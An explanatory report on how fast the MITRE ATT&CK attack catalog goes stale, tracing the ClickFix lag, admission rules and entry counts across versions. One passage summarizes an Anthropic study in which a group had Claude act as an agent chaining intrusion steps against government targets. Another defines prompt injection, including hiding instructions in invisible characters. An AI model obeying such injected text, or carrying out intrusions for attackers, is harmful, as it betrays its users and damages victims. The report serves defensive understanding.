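# The growth of MITRE ATT&amp;CK as a measure of how fast attack catalogs go stale

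## What ATT&amp;CK is, and what it means for a catalog to go stale

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalog of the methods intruders use to break into computer systems and get what they want once inside. The name stands for Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge. MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organization, maintains the catalog and publishes a new version about every six months. Security staff mostly view it as a matrix, a wide table with attackers' goals as column headings and the known ways of reaching each goal listed beneath. The largest matrix had 227 techniques and 479 more specific variants in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Attackers change their methods, so a list of them can go stale, and ATT&CK's many dated versions provide a rare opportunity to study how fast this happens.

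### A five-day intrusion in the catalog's terms

*CONTInuing the Bazar Ransomware Story* (The DFIR Report, 2021) describes an August 2021 attack in which an unidentified group broke into an organization's network, stole its files and encrypted most of its computers for ransom. The attack probably began with a phishing email that carried a Word document. Someone opened the document and allowed its macros (small built-in programs) to run, which installed BazarLoader, a program that fetches other malicious software. Within two hours the attackers were typing commands by hand through Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling other people's machines remotely. They listed the network's shared folders, moved on to a server and copied data to MEGA, a cloud storage service. They looked over the backup server on the second day, copied out more data on the fourth, and launched the Conti ransomware on the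 fifth.

About a year later, MITRE turned this account into a page of the catalog. *C0015* (2022) breaks the five days into 34 entries. Each entry is a technique or sub-technique with its own number, and there are 17 of each.

The theft of the files shows how the levels fit together. The *tactic*, the attacker's immediate goal, was exfiltration, which means getting data out of the network. Each tactic is a column of the matrix. The *technique*, a way of reaching that goal, was Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567). The *sub-technique*, a more specific variant, was Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002). The *procedure*, one attacker's concrete use of a technique, was the command this group typed. It ran Rclone, a file-copying program, to send files less than two years old to a MEGA account at a capped transfer speed.

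That cap earned the same command another entry, Data Transfer Size Limits. One procedure can fall under several techniques, and one technique can sit in several columns if it serves several goals. Nor do the columns form a fixed sequence. As MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, tactics have no set order and an intrusion need not include all of them. Six of the steps in the 2021 case look like this:

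| Day | What the attackers did | Tactic | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probably emailed a booby-trapped Word document | Initial access | Phishing: Spearphishing Attachment |
| 1 | Searched the network for shared folders | Discovery | Network Share Discovery |
| 1 and 4 | Copied files to MEGA | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over Web Service: Exfiltration to Cloud Storage |
| 2 | Opened a remote desktop session on the backup server | Lateral movement | Remote Services: Remote Desktop Protocol |
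| 5 | Installed AnyDesk, a legitimate remote-control program | Command and control | Remote Access Software |
| 5 | Encrypted machines across the network | Impact | Data Encrypted for Impact |

Filing an attack this way takes judgment. The DFIR Report put AnyDesk under persistence, the goal of keeping a foothold, while MITRE chose an entry under command and control, the goal of steering compromised machines. The DFIR analysts also thought the attackers had tried to extract login credentials from a computer's memory with a tool called Process Hacker. MITRE recorded that the group had obtained the tool but left out the suspected attempt. Two careful readers of the same report can produce somewhat different lists, which matters for anyone who wants to use the entries as data.

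### From a spreadsheet to a common language

ATT&CK began as a fix for a communication problem in the Fort Meade Experiment, a MITRE research program. From 2010, the program used a closely monitored part of MITRE's own network to study how defenders might catch intruders who were already inside. A red team played the attackers, a blue team defended, and a white team observed. In 2013 the observers noticed that the red team was not behaving like real attackers, but when they asked it to change, they had no shared vocabulary to explain what they wanted, as project leader Adam Pennington recalled in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*. The team of Pennington's officemate Blake Strom then listed the behavior of real attackers in an Excel spreadsheet, according to MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense*.

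The first full ATT&CK model dates from September 2013 and dealt mainly with office networks running Windows. MITRE released it to the public in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. *MITRE ATT&CK*, the design paper by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018, revised 2020), gives this history and the main measure of success in the Fort Meade work: "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" MITRE built the list to score defenders against known attacks, not to estimate how much remained unknown.

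The catalog now has three domains, each with its own matrix. Enterprise covers company networks, including cloud services. Mobile, which MITRE added in 2017, covers Android and Apple phones. The newest, added in 2020, covers industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment at sites such as waterworks.

ATT&CK's users have spread well beyond the people who run exercises. Intelligence analysts describe hacking groups by the techniques they favor, which makes reports from different firms comparable. Testers imitate a group by working through its list of techniques. Buyers compare security products by the techniques each one detects. *SoK* (Roy, Panaousis and colleagues, 2023), a review of research and industry practice, adds risk assessment and professional training, and names NATO and the US Department of Homeland Security among the users. In a 2022 survey cited by MITRE (2026),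 more than 80% of North American organizations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations strategy. MITRE has an interest in that figure, but there is little doubt that ATT&CK is widely used. Its benefits are less clear. Roy and colleagues found a lack of studies on how well it supports intrusion detection in real settings.

Organizations commonly use the matrix by marking the techniques they can detect and treating the unmarked cells as work to do. Strom and colleagues warn that full coverage is unrealistic and that the catalog was never meant as a checklist. Some techniques consist of ordinary commands that staff run every day, such as the one that displays a computer's network settings, and an alarm on each use would produce more alerts than analysts could handle. People use the catalog as a checklist anyway, which becomes a problem when it is stale, because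 a technique missing from the matrix has no blank cell to show that a defense is needed.

### Four ways to go stale

People who call a catalog stale may have any of four faults in mind, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

The simplest form of staleness is a gap, where attackers use a technique that has no entry. The technique need not be new. The original project covered only what intruders do after they have broken in, so it left out phishing emails like the one in the 2021 case. ATT&CK later expanded to include the earlier stages of an attack, so its entry for phishing is much more recent than phishing itself.

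Dead entries are the opposite problem. They describe things attackers no longer do, and they are hard to find because firms report attacks that happened and rarely report that a method has fallen out of use. MITRE removes entries in two ways. It *revokes* one when another entry replaces it, and *deprecates* one when nothing does. But removal is weak evidence that attackers have stopped using a technique. The Mobile technique Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means last appeared in version 11, and MITRE restored it in version 20, in October 2026. Pennington told Help Net Security that the field "changes slowly over time" and that behavior from the catalog's first years is still in use. The attackers of 2021 are consistent with that account. They pasted in a command without replacing the placeholder "ip" with a real address, and The DFIR Report thought this was a sign that they were working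 from a prepared manual.

A catalog's arrangement can also become outdated while its contents are still right. Until April 2026, a single tactic, Defense Evasion, covered both hiding from security software and disabling it. MITRE then split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists the split among the biggest changes in version 19. In the same release, MITRE revoked nine entries for industrial control systems and regrouped their contents as sub-techniques. For instance, Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials became sub-techniques of a broader technique, Insecure Credentials. MITRE made these changes because the old scheme had become awkward to use, not because of anything attackers had done.

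The fourth and least obvious fault is that defenders can no longer use the entries to tell a dangerous attacker from an ordinary one, even though every entry may be accurate and every attack may fit. The best evidence comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 actions it sorted fitted into ATT&CK's categories. The study also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the help the AI model could give and the likely damage. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its score (0.27).

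The highest-scoring account belonged to a group that had used Anthropic's Claude to break into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-scoring accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues argue that the group stood out because it had an AI agent link the steps together and choose the next one, largely without a human. ATT&CK had no ID for this use of an AI agent.

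The researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, so the perfect fit is weak evidence about whether attackers do things that the catalog lacks. The risk score is Anthropic's own, and it partly measures what is being studied, since it rises with the help that the AI could give. The 54 accounts that used the model for lateral movement, or spreading from machine to machine inside a network, had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Defenders could therefore still learn something from which techniques an attacker used, even if they could learn rather little from how many. MITRE could add the missing category, which is close to what Guru and colleagues propose, and version 20 did add some techniques that involve AI. But coordination is a property of the whole attack, so another entry in a table of separate steps might not capture it.

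### What a count of entries would have to track

Of these faults, people most want to measure gaps, and counting entries is a tempting way to do it because the counts are public, dated, and go back years. If MITRE adds an entry whenever attackers take up something new, the list's growth should show how fast attackers invent, and therefore how quickly an old copy becomes incomplete.

For that to work, each added entry would have to stand for one behavior that attackers had recently adopted, and the catalog's level of detail and the range of technology it covers would have to stay the same from version to version. The level of detail changed all at once in 2020, when MITRE introduced sub-techniques because some techniques had become very broad and others very narrow. MITRE (2020) reports that the Enterprise matrix went from 266 techniques to 156, with 272 sub-techniques beneath them. Mainly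 because of this editing, the number of techniques fell by 41% while the total number of entries rose by 61%.

The flow of information to MITRE would have to be steady too, and it may not be. MITRE admits entries mainly on public evidence of use, and Strom and colleagues state in the 2018 edition of their paper that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. Staff time is also limited. MITRE says that it tries to include most reporting on hacking groups "but can only get to so much". A release with many new entries may therefore result from new attacker behavior, an increase in published reports, or editors catching up on old material.

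Defenders most need to know the *missing share*, the fraction of current attacker activity that no catalog entry describes. Even a perfect count of new techniques would not measure it. If attackers carry out 1,000 actions and 950 of them match an entry, the missing share is 5%, whether the other 50 actions are one popular technique or fifty obscure ones. Neither the 950 nor the 1,000 can be worked out from the number of entries. A catalog could therefore double in size while its missing share grows, and one that has stopped growing could be either nearly complete or neglected.

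ATT&CK is a *living catalog*, a list that its maintainers revise on an ongoing schedule and publish in numbered versions. According to MITRE's *Version History*, the first part of the version number rises with each regular release and the second with small corrections. Pennington told Help Net Security that MITRE had tried shorter and longer intervals between releases before settling on six months, which suits both the firms that build the catalog into their products and the people who want updates quickly.

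Strom and colleagues suggest that their process could serve for taxonomies of hostile behavior in other fields. AI is an obvious candidate. Researchers already keep lists of the risks it poses, and AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. These frameworks often rely on *capability triggers*, which are levels of AI capability, named in advance, at which a developer commits to added safeguards or a halt. This raises the questions of how fast a list like ATT&CK ages and whether a continually updated list is a workable model for the risks of AI. Even if ATT&CK ages slowly, the same approach might not work for AI, because MITRE can usually wait for someone to report an attack before it writes the entry, whereas a capability trigger is of little use unless the developer has written it down before the capability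 arrives.

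## How a technique gets from first use into the catalog and into defenders' tools

An attacker uses a technique, a victim or a security firm notices it, and somebody publishes an account. The account then has to reach MITRE, whose team decides whether the technique deserves an entry and holds any new entry for the next release. Each of these steps adds to the *lag*, the time from a technique's first known use to its appearance in the catalog. A technique can also drop out along the way and never get an entry. After the release, the makers of security products still have to load the new version.

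The path through this chain is unusually well dated for a trick that security firms call ClickFix. A web page or an email attachment shows a fake error message or a fake check that the visitor is human. When the visitor clicks the button to fix the problem, the page silently copies a command to the clipboard. It then shows instructions for pasting the command into Windows and running it, so victims install the malicious software themselves.

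Proofpoint's *From Clipboard to Compromise* dates the security firm's first sighting of the technique to March 1, 2024, in a campaign of more than 100,000 emails to thousands of organizations. Proofpoint published it on June 17, according to Dark Reading's *Cut & Paste Tactics Import Malware to Unwitting Victims*. On October 29, the US Department of Health and Human Services sent the health sector an alert with a chronology of the campaigns, HHS (2024). Two days later, MITRE released version 16 of ATT&CK without an entry for the technique. MITRE's *User Execution* (2025) gives March 18, 2025, as the creation date of the eventual entry, Malicious Copy and Paste, which reached users with version 17 on April 22.

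| Stretch of the ClickFix lag | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting to Proofpoint's public report | 108 | 26% |
| Public report to creation of the entry | 274 | 66% |
| Creation of the entry to release | 35 | 8% |
| Total | 417 | 100% |

Three quarters of the delay came after a description of the technique was public. If MITRE had finished the entry in time for version 16, the delay would have been 244 days instead of 417.

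### Attacks that nobody reports

Proofpoint first saw ClickFix on March 1. Attackers may have tried it earlier, but probably not much earlier, since Microsoft dates its own first sighting to between March and June 2024. The two firms caught it early partly because the attackers sent so many emails. The group behind the March campaign, which Proofpoint calls TA571, sends bulk spam for other criminals, and 100,000 emails are hard to hide. A spy group that tries a new method on five targets might go unnoticed for years.

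ClickFix was hard to detect on the victim's machine. Proofpoint explains that the victim runs the code by hand, with no suspicious file directly involved, and that antivirus software has trouble inspecting the clipboard. Researchers can measure lag only for techniques that somebody has detected, because an undetected attack has no first sighting.

Even after detection, many incidents stay private. In the 2018 design paper, Strom and colleagues suggested separating the technique from the sensitive details of such cases, so that MITRE's team could still count it as circumstantial evidence. MITRE (2020) kept this provision in the paper's next edition but ruled out leaked or classified material as a basis for its threat intelligence. A technique that only an intelligence agency has seen is most likely to enter the catalog if somebody writes about it openly.

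Published reports cover some targets much better than others. Strom and colleagues noted that firms report fewer incidents on Linux and Mac computers than on Windows, at least for the persistent, well-organized groups that ATT&CK mostly follows. MITRE's FAQ still asks for Mac and Linux contributions. The focus on persistent groups is another bias, since ordinary criminals may favor different methods.

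Regional bias is harder to establish. The best clue is the list of several hundred contributors on MITRE's *Contribute* page for prospective contributors. It includes staff of NEC in Japan, AhnLab in South Korea, ESET in Slovakia and banks in Singapore and Canada, but none of China's large security companies. The list is evidence of where MITRE's contributors work, which is only loosely related to where attacks happen. Outside contributions are also few enough for one employer to stand out. MITRE credits 12 contributors in the October 2026 release notes, and three of them work for NEC.

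### The admission rule

MITRE's *admission rule*, the evidence it requires before adding an entry, is now strict. According to *Contribute*, the team adds only techniques that attackers have used in real operations, which excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and methods that only red teams have used. Submitters must describe the behavior, supply evidence of real use, name the closest existing entries and explain how the technique differs from them. MITRE gives priority to commonly used behaviors with clear public references and warns that it may not be able to answer everyone.

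The rule used to be looser. The 2018 and 2020 editions of the design paper both describe four grades of evidence, any of which the team could accept. The right-hand column below shows how the wording of *Contribute* would apply to those older grades.

| Older grade | What it meant | Under the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Public sources describe real use | Admissible |
| Reported, non-public | Private sources describe real use, and the technique itself is public knowledge | Possible, but with low priority |
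| Underreported | Attackers probably use it, but those who know can't easily say so | Doubtful |
| Unreported | No source describes use by attackers, though red teams may have published it | Excluded |

For the "unreported" grade, editors used their own judgment of how useful a technique was and how likely attackers were to adopt it. MITRE still describes something like this older practice in its FAQ, where it says it also draws on published research into new techniques because attackers often adopt them quickly. That text may be outdated, since the same page lists only Enterprise and Mobile as parts of ATT&CK and omits industrial control systems.

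The strict rule makes entries more useful as data, since each new entry should represent something attackers have done. But it also makes some lag unavoidable, because a technique can't be listed until attackers have used it. Under the older rule, the team could list a red team's method before any attacker had adopted it. The preference for commonly used behaviors adds to the lag, because a technique has to spread before it is common.

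Prompt injection illustrates the delay. An attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. A January 2025 article, which MITRE's editors cite in a different entry, described a version that uses invisible characters. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) lists prompt injection among the additions in version 20, released in October 2026, almost 21 months later. Judging by its title, the January 2025 article may have been a warning rather than a report of an attack. If so, the rule was meant to cause some of that delay.

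Organizations that don't want to wait for a catalog update can write private entries. The program of MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* (2025), the catalog's annual conference, includes a talk by Jared Quinn of the FBI about malicious code in medical image files. Quinn used MITRE's own software to add a custom sub-technique for such files, with defenses and detection methods. An entry like this can serve one organization or sector, but nobody else's tools will recognize it.

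### A new entry, or a line in an old one

Once the evidence is good enough, the team decides where the behavior belongs. In 2018, Strom and colleagues wrote that the team could create a new technique or widen an existing one. The 2020 edition added a third option, the sub-technique.

Editors first ask which tactic the behavior serves and whether the catalog already lists something similar under that tactic. If it does, they compare how attackers carry out the two behaviors, what data defenders need to detect each one, what measures would stop each one, and whether the catalog's users would naturally group them together. If the new behavior works the same way and defenders counter it the same way, editors usually add it to the existing entry as a variation. If it is a specific way of doing something the catalog already covers in general terms, it is a candidate for a sub-technique.

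Popularity can also affect whether a technique gets its own entry. PowerShell, the Windows command language that ClickFix exploits, is one of many scripting tools, and the editors could have left it under a general entry for scripting. Strom and colleagues explain that it got a separate entry because many groups used it and because it had its own logging and defenses.

Most reports don't lead to a new entry. If a group uses a known technique, the team adds the case to that technique's page as a procedure example. The example goes under a sub-technique if the report has enough detail and under the broader technique if it doesn't, but never under both. *Contribute* warns that many submissions strengthen existing entries in this way. MITRE (2020) calls the process "as much of an art as it is a science".

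When editors absorb a new behavior into an old entry, the number of entries stays the same, so a count of entries misses the change in what attackers do. But each entry also has a version number, which changes when the entry is edited. A new name or a change of scope raises the first part of the number, and small edits such as an added example raise the second. Someone looking for absorbed behaviors could therefore start with the entries whose first number has gone up, though they would also find entries that MITRE had only renamed or moved to another tactic.

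MITRE could have filed ClickFix under an existing entry, but made it a new sub-technique of User Execution, which covers attacks that depend on the victim running something. Red Canary's *Malicious Copy and Paste*, a page from another security firm, recommends two ready-made tests for ClickFix, one listed under Spearphishing Link and the other under Malicious File. MITRE credits seven outside contributors on the new entry, including AhnLab's SeungYoul Yoo. With that many contributors, it is unlikely that MITRE was unaware of the trick for most of those 274 days, but the entry doesn't include the dates of their submissions.

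AI creates many borderline cases. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) says MITRE classifies behavior rather than tools, on the view that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the underlying actions. On that view, asking a chatbot about a target company's staff is much the same as using a search engine, which the catalog already covered. MITRE still created a separate entry, Query Public AI Services, in version 19.

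### Measured lags for five entries

Few entries have a first sighting as clear as ClickFix's. For the others, the oldest dated source in the entry's reference list is a rough substitute. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research center that MITRE runs with partner companies, gives the references for everything that version 19 added in April 2026 in its *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. Some of those "added" entries are old ones that got new numbers when version 19 reorganized the catalog. The four below appear to be new.

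| Entry | Starting date | Release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Copy and Paste | March 1, 2024 (first sighting) | April 22, 2025 | 14 |
| Query Public AI Services | February 14, 2024 (oldest source) | April 28, 2026 | 26 |
| Hiding code in invisible Unicode characters | January 22, 2025 (oldest source) | April 28, 2026 | 15 |
| Creating fake audio, images and video | 2022 (oldest source) | April 28, 2026 | 40, from the end of 2022 |
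| Creating fake written material | August 29, 2025 (oldest source) | April 28, 2026 | 8 |

The last four figures are lower bounds, because attackers normally use a technique before anyone writes about it and editors don't have to cite the earliest account. The entry on written material, for example, covers phishing lures and decoy documents, such as the emailed Word file that probably started the 2021 ransomware attack. Measured from that attack, the lag is 56 months, seven times the figure in the table. During that time the Phishing entry already covered sending such emails, and version 19 added an entry for preparing them. A long lag can therefore mean that MITRE gave old behavior a separate entry, and doesn't necessarily mean that the catalog had a gap.

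The measured lag can also be too long, because the oldest source may describe something attackers could do rather than something they have done. Invisible Unicode characters take up space in a file without showing on screen, so attackers can hide code in what looks like blank text. The oldest reference for the Unicode entry is the January 2025 article on prompt injection, but the first that clearly concerns a tool in criminal use is an April 2025 report on the phishing kit Tycoon2FA. Measuring from that report cuts the lag from 15 months to about 12.5.

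The reference lists also give the date on which someone retrieved each source, which helps show what caused the delays. The oldest source for Query Public AI Services is a Microsoft report on how hostile groups were using AI. Someone working on the catalog retrieved it on March 11, 2024, 26 days after publication, presumably for another entry. More than 25 of the 26 months between the report and the new entry came after that, so the catalog's staff had the evidence early, and the long wait was for a decision that the behavior deserved its own entry. All seven references in the Unicode entry, by contrast, were retrieved on April 21, 2026, one week before the release. That suggests a late rush, unless an editor simply rechecked the links that day.

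Most of the lag comes from deciding what to add to the catalog, rather than from waiting for the next release. If finished entries arrived evenly through the year, a six-month release cycle would delay them by three months on average. The ClickFix entry waited 35 days. More frequent releases would shorten the lag a little.

Five hand-picked entries can't provide a reliable average lag, especially since four come from a single release with an unusual number of AI-related additions. They do show that a lag of more than a year is not exceptional. The longer the lag, the more techniques are in use but unlisted at any moment.

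The harm a lag does depends on what attackers do in the meantime. ClickFix spread quickly. Before the end of 2024, Proofpoint's *Security Brief* described it as flooding the threat landscape. TechRadar's *State-sponsored actors spotted using ClickFix hacking tool developed by criminals* reports that Proofpoint saw Iranian, Russian and North Korean groups use it in the last quarter of that year. On March 14, 2025, four days before MITRE created the entry, Krebs on Security (2025) reported that it had "gone mainstream". Red Canary ranked it eighth among the techniques it detected in 2025, with 13.9% of its customers affected.

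Such a fast rise may be rare. Brian Donohue, also of Red Canary, argued at ATT&CKcon that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years and that the impression of constant change is mostly an illusion. If that is right, a year's delay usually does defenders little harm, because the techniques that matter most are already in the catalog. ClickFix is a harmful exception because it became one of the most common techniques within about a year of its first sighting.

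### From the release to the defender's screen

A new version of ATT&CK helps most defenders only after someone builds it into the products they use. Bergeron and Robbins (2025) explain in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* that tools based on the catalog typically stay tied to the version that was current when they were built. Each release therefore makes existing tools a little more out of date.

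ATT&CK Sync, a free website from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists every difference between the version of ATT&CK a user has and the version they want. A companion program, Mappings Editor, is for people who maintain tables linking security measures to ATT&CK entries. It compares a table with a newer version of the catalog and flags every row in which an entry's number, name, description or recommended defenses have changed. These tools make the differences quick to find, but a person still has to work out what each change means for a security product, and a reorganization creates far more of that work than a handful of new entries.

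Some vendors fall well behind. In 2026, a Palo Alto Networks customer posted a complaint on the security company's user forum titled *Cortex XDR MITRE ATT&CK v16*. Cortex XDR is the company's attack detection product, and customers who write their own detection rules pick an ATT&CK label for each from a menu. Support staff had told the customer that the menu used version 16, from October 2024, and that the company planned to move to version 17. When version 19 came out in April 2026, the menu still looked the same, though the company's own threat researchers were using version 19 labels in their reports. A customer writing a rule based on a report labeled Defense Impairment, a tactic new in version 19, could file it under the old "Evasion" label or leave the field blank. The customer asked the company to commit to something like a 90-day deadline for updating the menu after each release.

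This is one customer's account, partly inferred from what the menu showed, and it doesn't include a reply from the company. If it is accurate, Cortex XDR had no label for ClickFix 26 months after Proofpoint's first sighting, because ATT&CK did not add that entry until version 17. The product may well have blocked ClickFix attacks anyway, but its users had no way to record that it did, so they couldn't tell from their own charts whether they had a defense.

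Other resources built on the catalog have lagged less visibly. The two tests that Red Canary recommends for ClickFix still carry the numbers of older entries, so someone who searches by the new number could miss them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1204.004 Malicious Copy and Paste* links the entry to VERIS, a standard vocabulary for recording security incidents, but the nearest match there is a type of malware called "Other". Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates across enterprise, mobile, and ICS* describes how version 18 replaced single-sentence detection notes with structured guidance for each technique. MITRE created the guidance for ClickFix on October 21, 2025, seven months after the entry itself.

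Loading the newest version of ATT&CK doesn't mean that a product detects the techniques in it, so a vendor could update its labels the day after a release and leave its customers no safer. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* include a case study of 144 detection rules for Windows, which found that a rule's ATT&CK label is a poor indicator of how well the rule works. Another case study, on the behavior of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, found that a product can be listed as covering many techniques but miss many of the ways attackers carry them out.

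### The Advisory Council

In February 2026, MITRE set up an ATT&CK Advisory Council to guide the catalog's long-term development. MITRE (2026) calls the council independent, although two of its 12 members are MITRE employees, including ATT&CK's leader, Adam Pennington. The others come from Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike, Huntress, Recorded Future, Tidal Cyber, JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, Purdue University and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The council advises on strategy, content, methods and quality standards, relations with users, and sustaining the program.

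The council has no governing authority. MITRE has agreed to consider its recommendations but can reject them. On paper, this limits the council's effect on the admission rule and on how many months techniques wait for a decision, since MITRE controls both.

Its members may have more influence through their employers, which don't include Palo Alto Networks. Several of these companies investigate intrusions or sell security products, so they could publish their findings sooner and adopt new ATT&CK versions faster without asking MITRE. The announcement doesn't commit them to either or set a target for the time between an attack and a catalog entry.

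## The count of techniques from version to version, and what the growth consists of

The table shows the total number of entries in the Enterprise matrix, net of removals, from 2018, when MITRE began numbering its releases. ATT&CK had no sub-techniques before 2020, so the earlier rows count only techniques.

| Version | Released | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
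| 1 | January 2018 | 188 | – | 188 | – |
| 2 | April 2018 | 219 | – | 219 | +31 |
| 3 | October 2018 | 224 | – | 224 | +5 |
| 6 | October 2019 | 266 | – | 266 | +42 |
| 7 | July 2020 | 156 | 272 | 428 | +162 |
| 9 | April 2021 | 185 | 367 | 552 | +124 |
| 10 | October 2021 | 188 | 379 | 567 | +15 |
| 11 | April 2022 | 191 | 386 | 577 | +10 |
| 12 | October 2022 | 193 | 401 | 594 | +17 |
| 13 | April 2023 | – | – | 607 | +13 |
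| 14 | October 2023 | 201 | 424 | 625 | +18 |
| 15 | April 2024 | 202 | 435 | 637 | +12 |
| 16 | October 2024 | 203 | 453 | 656 | +19 |
| 17 | April 2025 | 211 | 468 | 679 | +23 |
| 18 | October 2025 | 216 | 475 | 691 | +12 |
| 19 | April 2026 | 222 | 475 | 697 | +6 |
| 20 | October 2026 | 227 | 479 | 706 | +9 |

Nearly all of these figures come from MITRE's release notes. The version 3 figure comes from a history of the catalog by the security vendor D3 Security, *See the Evolution of the MITRE ATT&CK Framework from 2015 to Now*. The version 13 total of 607 is the version 14 total minus the 18 new Enterprise entries that Roddie-Fonseca counted in *MITRE's Updated ATT&CK Framework*. MITRE lists no Enterprise removals in version 14.

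The matrix grew from 567 entries in version 10 to 706 in version 20, released almost exactly five years later. That is about 4.5% a year ((706 ÷ 567)^(1/4.98) − 1), a rate at which it would double in roughly 16 years. It gained 27, 31, 31 and 35 entries in the four years to October 2025, but only 15, or about 2%, in the following year.

Of the 139 entries gained since version 10, 100 are sub-techniques. Most of the growth therefore consists of finer detail beneath broader headings.

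The growth rate also depends heavily on the starting point. From version 7 it is more than 8% a year, because the matrix gained 139 entries in the 15 months between versions 7 and 10, the same number as in the next five years. Entries were added about four times as fast in 2020 and 2021 because MITRE was merging another catalog into ATT&CK, and there is no sign that attackers were four times as inventive in those years.

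### What makes the total rise and fall

Six kinds of change move the total, and only new behavior bears directly on how fast attackers invent things.

| Kind of change | What happens | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| New behavior | MITRE lists something that attackers took up within about three years before the release | Up |
| Late documentation | MITRE lists something that attackers had done for longer, and that no entry covered | Up |
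| Own entry | MITRE gives a separate entry to behavior that the catalog already covered, or adds a heading above it | Up |
| Wider scope | MITRE starts to cover a kind of activity or technology that it had left out | Up, sometimes by a lot |
| Split or renumbering | MITRE divides existing entries or moves them to new numbers | Up or level |
| Merger or withdrawal | MITRE combines entries or drops them | Down |

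The three-year limit is arbitrary, but some limit is necessary because MITRE's admission rule ensures that nothing is brand new when it enters the catalog.

ARP cache poisoning is a clear case of late documentation. Computers on an office network use a protocol called ARP to find each other, and an attacker who sends false answers can route their traffic through a machine the attacker chooses. Security staff knew the trick by the 1990s, but MITRE didn't add it to ATT&CK until version 8, in October 2020.

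User demand can determine when MITRE adds a whole technology to ATT&CK. MITRE said in October 2019 that it had given cloud services higher priority because of "overwhelming demand", although there were few public reports of attacks on them. Outside contributors suggested almost all the cloud techniques. In version 9, MITRE (2021) added containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and Google Workspace, a set of office programs. According to SecurityWeek, MITRE had concluded that container attacks were "publicly under reported", and it wanted Google's customers to have the coverage that Microsoft's customers already had for Office 365. Some of the behavior may have been new to attackers, but the dates of these entries aren't evidence of that.

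Some of the growth comes from giving old behavior its own entry. Version 15 added a sub-technique for encrypted or encoded files, which shares a broad objective with several existing entries, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Its parent technique, Obfuscated Files or Information, already mentions encrypted payloads. MITRE's *ATT&CK Changes Between v15.1 and v16.0* lists another example, a sub-technique of Account Manipulation for adding an account to a group. Administrators have managed permissions through groups for decades, and intruders have presumably abused those groups for nearly as long.

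### Wider scope

Changes of scope have produced the biggest increases in the count. In 2018 MITRE kept a separate catalog, PRE-ATT&CK, for what attackers do before they break in. Version 2 moved part of it into the Enterprise matrix as the Initial Access tactic. The number of techniques rose by 31, and MITRE attributed 23 of the additions to other sources, so about a quarter of the increase came from PRE-ATT&CK.

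In its April 2019 release, MITRE created the Impact tactic for attacks that damage data or make systems unavailable. The tactic accounted for 14 of the 21 techniques added in that release. It covers ransomware, which criminals had been using long before then.

In version 8, MITRE retired the rest of PRE-ATT&CK and moved its contents into two new Enterprise tactics, according to its *archived changelog*. These are Reconnaissance, which covers research on a target, and Resource Development, which covers getting tools, accounts and servers ready. In version 20, the two tactics hold 97 of the 706 entries, or 14%, based on the column sizes in Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*. A few of those entries were added later, but MITRE created the two tactics because it changed its mind about where an attack begins.

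More recent changes have been smaller. Version 14, released in 2023, added Financial Theft and voice phishing (phishing by telephone) in what MITRE called a "minor scoping change." Both crimes existed before then. According to MITRE, version 17 added ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual computers on one physical machine, as a separate platform.

MITRE can also widen the scope without adding to the total. In version 12, it renamed the technique Indicator Removal on Host, which covers destroying evidence of a break-in, to Indicator Removal so that it would apply to cloud services. MITRE's *ATT&CK Changes Between v11.3 and v12.0* shows that the same release also added a sub-technique for deleting mailbox data. A single decision about scope can therefore change the count, the definition of an existing technique, or both.

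### Splits, mergers and entries that come back

The most extreme reorganization came in 2020, when MITRE introduced sub-techniques. It listed roughly 200 entries as new and gave a reason for each. Most often, the editors had split the behavior out of an existing technique. Dozens more were existing techniques that had become sub-techniques, or umbrella entries that grouped older ones. MITRE added three sub-techniques of Account Discovery "for parity with Create Account". Only one entry, Compromise Client Software Binary, has the explanation "New technique based on contribution".

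Some of those splits didn't last. In 2020 MITRE created separate sub-techniques for the Linux and Windows versions of *at*, a command that schedules programs. In April 2022 it merged the Linux one into a general entry. The total rose by one and then fell by one, although attackers could use the command throughout.

In version 17, MITRE merged two sub-techniques about DLLs, files of shared code that Windows programs load as they run. Both described ways to make a legitimate program load an attacker's DLL. MITRE said that they overlapped and that users often confused them. The merge reduced the number of entries by one, though attackers could still use both methods.

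Withdrawals are rarer. In 2020 MITRE deprecated five Enterprise techniques, including Hypervisor and Shared Webroot, for "lack of in the wild use". It seems to have been removing entries admitted under its older, looser rule, not methods that attackers had stopped using.

MITRE also sometimes restores techniques it has withdrawn. In October 2025 it restored the Mobile technique Abuse Accessibility Features, which had last appeared in version 6, a version MITRE replaced in 2020. Another restored technique accounts for all of the Mobile matrix's growth in version 20, from 77 techniques to 78.

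### Net change and gross additions

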